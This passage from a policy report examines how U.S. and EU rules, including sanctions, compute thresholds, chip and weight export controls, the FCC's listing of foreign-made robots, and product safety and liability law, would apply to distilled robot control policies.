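IAPS argues that detection without penalties is unlikely to stop companies that already knew they were breaking the terms of service. It recommends that the government consider putting such companies on the Entity List. It also suggests looking at a 2022 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from major thefts of trade secrets, but concedes that treating distilled capabilities as a trade secret would be novel. CNAS holds that the existing evidence justifies action. Just Security favors letting the president choose whether to impose sanctions, because this leaves room to bargain with the companies and with Beijing.

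By October 2026, the U.S. government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. On November 20, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) still recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

Sanctions might hurt a robot maker more than a language-model company, because a robot maker needs a processor for every machine it sells. NVIDIA's humanoid design, for example, pairs a Chinese body with an American processor. But the government would first need evidence that the company had copied a policy, and no public case of this exists.

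The main objection is that the rules could apply too broadly. The Center for Data Innovation supports H.R. 8283 but says its definition of an attack relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports proposals to limit the rules to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

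Suppose a university in Zurich pays for an American robot policy and trains a small student model on its outputs to study how copies fail. If the terms of use forbid this, the bill as introduced would make the university an "entity of concern", because the definition includes any foreign organization that carries out an extraction attack. The government could decline to impose sanctions, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the study.

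Lambert, who uses distillation to build open models, warns that broad action against it could harm open research. This objection seems stronger in robotics than in language models. Robot researchers routinely distill policies to fit them onto small computers, and there is no known campaign of theft to weigh against the harm. Most of that work uses researchers' own teacher models or open ones, which H.R. 8283 would not restrict. But universities and cloud companies might avoid lawful distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed.

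The measures could still affect robots indirectly. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models. One of them, the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, operated real robots about as well as π0.5 in Yuan and colleagues' tests. If distillation made Qwen better at operating robots, stopping distillation would slow the spread of robot capability even if no robot policies were protected. But nobody has measured how much of Qwen's ability came from distillation.

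### Training thresholds

Several laws apply only to models that took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. These obligations began in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

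OpenVLA shows how far robot policies fall below these numbers. Its developers started from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the language model took

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Teaching it to control robots then took 14 days on 64 A100 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it averaged 40 percent of that, the robot training took

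21,500 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 1 × 10²² operations.

The total is about 9.4 × 10²². The pretrained vision components would add somewhat more, so 10²³ is a fair round number. The table compares this with other training runs. Where the actual GPU speed is unknown, it uses an upper limit of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each GPU.

| Training run | Operations | Fraction of the EU threshold |
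|---|---|---|
| Peg task, teacher and student (150 GPU-hours) | At most 2 × 10²⁰ | 1/60,000 |
| Walking experts for a thousand bodies (160 GPUs, five days) | At most 2 × 10²² | 1/500 |
| OpenVLA, including its language model | About 10²³ | 1/100 |

Training on more video won't quickly bring robot models over the EU's compute threshold. At five frames a second and 256 tokens per frame, a model the size of π0.7, with 5 billion parameters, would process about 1.9 trillion tokens if trained once on the 403,000 hours of human video that NVIDIA says it used for GR00T 2. That would take about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A much larger world model could cross it.

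A policy that only outputs actions may fall outside these EU rules anyway. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Training OpenVLA took almost exactly that many operations, but it generates robot actions.

Lowering the threshold to 10²³ would bring in many small language models unrelated to robots and still miss distilled students. Legislators could try to count the teacher's computing as part of the student's. The AI Act does this in part, because it counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. But generating a teacher's actions takes very little computing. The 70 GPU-hours of queries estimated earlier for merging three specialists would add less than 10²⁰ operations. Counting the teacher's original training would make a bigger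 difference, but then anyone who distilled a small policy from a very large public model could face the same duties as that model's developer.

Thresholds do affect the general-purpose models that operate robots. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-6 Astra, but the total is very probably far above 10²⁵ operations. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers of such models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Physical harm through a robot is not one of the four, although developers must also look for other risks.

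### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) listed several bills that would tighten the controls, including one on renting American chips over the cloud and another that would require advanced chips to verify their location. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November.

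Chip controls seem to slow large language-model developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. IAPS argues that the controls also limit distillation, because a large distillation campaign takes a lot of computing.

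That argument doesn't apply to robot skills. The peg task took only 150 GPU-hours, and even VIRAL, which needed an unusually large amount of computing power, used 64 GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 each, those GPUs would cost about $1.9 million. ChinaTechNews estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips, about 5,000 times as much, have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Controls that let through anywhere near that many chips can still hold back a company that wants a hundred thousand, but not a robotics laboratory that wants a few dozen.

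Chip controls matter most to groups that want to pretrain a new general robot model or train policies in very large simulations. They therefore affect people who build teacher models more than people who copy them, and could make copying more attractive.

### Weights and the models derived from them

A US rule from January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted models with published weights, and its threshold was about a thousand times too high to cover a model like OpenVLA.

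A control on robot weights could prevent future releases but couldn't recall π0.5, which people around the world have already downloaded. Several of the strongest open robot models come from American companies, so a purely American rule would restrict those and leave the Chinese ones available. For language models, by contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative to Chinese models.

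China is reportedly considering export controls on model weights. Its list of controlled technology exports has included some AI software, such as recommendation algorithms, since 2020. Controls on weights would reverse what the House committee describes as a deliberate Chinese strategy of spreading open models to make other countries dependent on them. If both governments restricted weights, groups elsewhere would have to rely on older models, and distilling those would become more valuable.

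Any control on weights has to specify whether a student counts as the same model as its teacher. One proposal that addresses this is Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for 2027. According to Zhou, it would bar the Defense Department from using models from listed Chinese companies, along with any model substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The provision was not law as of October.

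This rule could cover robot policies derived only indirectly from Chinese models. NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason1, a model that helps robots reason about physical scenes, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. If a robot policy then learned from Cosmos-Reason1, officials would have to decide whether it was still "substantially" Chinese. They would also depend on developers to disclose where their models came from. Distillation removed Liu and colleagues' watermark, so testing the finished policy might not reveal its origin.

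### The ban on new foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of listed equipment can't get it. The law required the FCC to act once a group of security agencies had determined that the robots were a risk.

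The listing covers mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots. According to the FCC's public notice, coverage depends on where the factory is, regardless of who owns it. The listing therefore includes humanoids that an American company builds in Vietnam, but may not include those that a foreign company builds in Ohio.

There are several exemptions:

- stores can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorized earlier
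- owners can keep using robots they already have
- the listing doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies
- the Department of War can approve individual models or classes of robot.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot must meet every condition in the definition, which covers only mobile devices. An arm bolted to a table therefore seems to be exempt. Most of the distilled manipulation skills described earlier, from inserting pegs to putting pens in a cup, ran on such arms.

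The listing addresses hijacking more directly than copying. K&L Gates cites an incident, included in the government's case, in which somebody gained remote access to reportedly as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. Fewer new foreign robots would mean fewer such targets, but the existing ones stay in use. The FCC issued a separate waiver that lets authorized robots receive, until at least January 1, 2029, software updates that protect consumers. Without updates, known security flaws would stay open. But the waiver also has to keep open a channel that attackers might use, and Vermeer and colleagues fear that a malicious update could turn many robots into weapons at once.

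The ban doesn't limit software, so an American can still download a Chinese robot policy, and a Chinese company can still distill an American one. It also doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling the same humanoid in Europe, Africa or Asia. At most, it slows the spread of robots within the United States.

Even there, it may mainly hold back American laboratories. The VIRAL and DoorMan teams, which included American researchers, both used the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. If the G1's successors can't get authorization, American laboratories will have to keep using the old model or find another robot, while laboratories abroad can buy the new one. But buyers who can't get Chinese robots may help an American industry grow. Vermeer and colleagues want the government to consider defending that industry, because they expect Chinese dominance to make espionage and sabotage easier.

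### Safety and liability rules

Deployment rules apply to the finished machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it and to protect its safety functions from tampering. Machine-learning software that performs a safety function, such as detecting people in a robot's path, faces stricter checks by an outside body if its behavior can keep evolving. A policy that picks up cups usually isn't a safety function, so it would avoid those checks, but the manufacturer would still have to consider what the policy could make a robot arm do.

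The regulation also covers changes made to robots after sale. Someone who modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, even by changing only its software, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for new protective measures. For example, if a factory installs a distilled policy that moves a robot arm twice as fast, and the arm now needs a fence, the factory may have to repeat the safety assessment. This applies whether the factory bought, downloaded or copied the policy.

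The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone hurt by a defective robot policy can seek compensation from the company that supplied it. Free software that people develop and share outside commercial activity is exempt. A university could therefore publish a distilled policy without this liability, but a company that built the policy into a robot would be liable for its defects. This protects open research better than a rule against publishing weights would.

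Other EU rules will take longer to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws, but most of its duties don't start until December 2027. The AI Act's requirements for AI built into regulated products were due to start in August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

These rules work best on companies that have customers, insurance and a reputation. A criminal who downloads a control policy and installs it on a homemade robot won't do a risk assessment. Liability also comes too late to prevent a deliberate attack.

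### Limits on what a robot can do

Vermeer and colleagues propose limiting robots' capabilities to what their jobs require. Their examples include reducing maximum speed and force, allowing software updates only through authorized wired charging stations, and adding a secure radio link that lets a person take control. Limiting a robot's grip strength makes it less dangerous whatever control policy it runs, including a stolen one.

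RAND suggests banning AGI from robots' controllers and using narrow AI instead, which a more general model could help to create. Distilling a general model into a small policy with one skill is a natural way to make such a narrow AI. A rule that discouraged distillation could therefore work against RAND's safety advice.

Distillation weakens another of their ideas, which is to give robots too little computing power to run an AGI model. In simulation, the VLA-AD student nearly matched a teacher 44 times its size, so a computer too small for a general model may still run several useful skills. The limit would still stop the robot from planning on its own, but if the robot had a network connection, an attacker could run the planner on a distant server and send instructions to distilled skills on the robot. Limits on computing power would therefore need to come with limits on who can communicate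 with the robot.

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND say there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, because the capabilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They would reserve complete bans for extreme cases, such as armed, generally capable robots in civilian hands. They expect enforcement to be difficult, since malicious builders will ignore a ban, legitimate companies may design around its wording, and inspectors can't check millions of machines.

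Distilled policies make inspection even harder, because an owner can replace a robot's policy within minutes after the robot passes. Manufacturers could prevent this by building robots that run only policies the manufacturer has digitally signed. But this would also stop a small laboratory or a farm from installing a policy it had distilled for its own robot, unless the manufacturer agreed to sign it.
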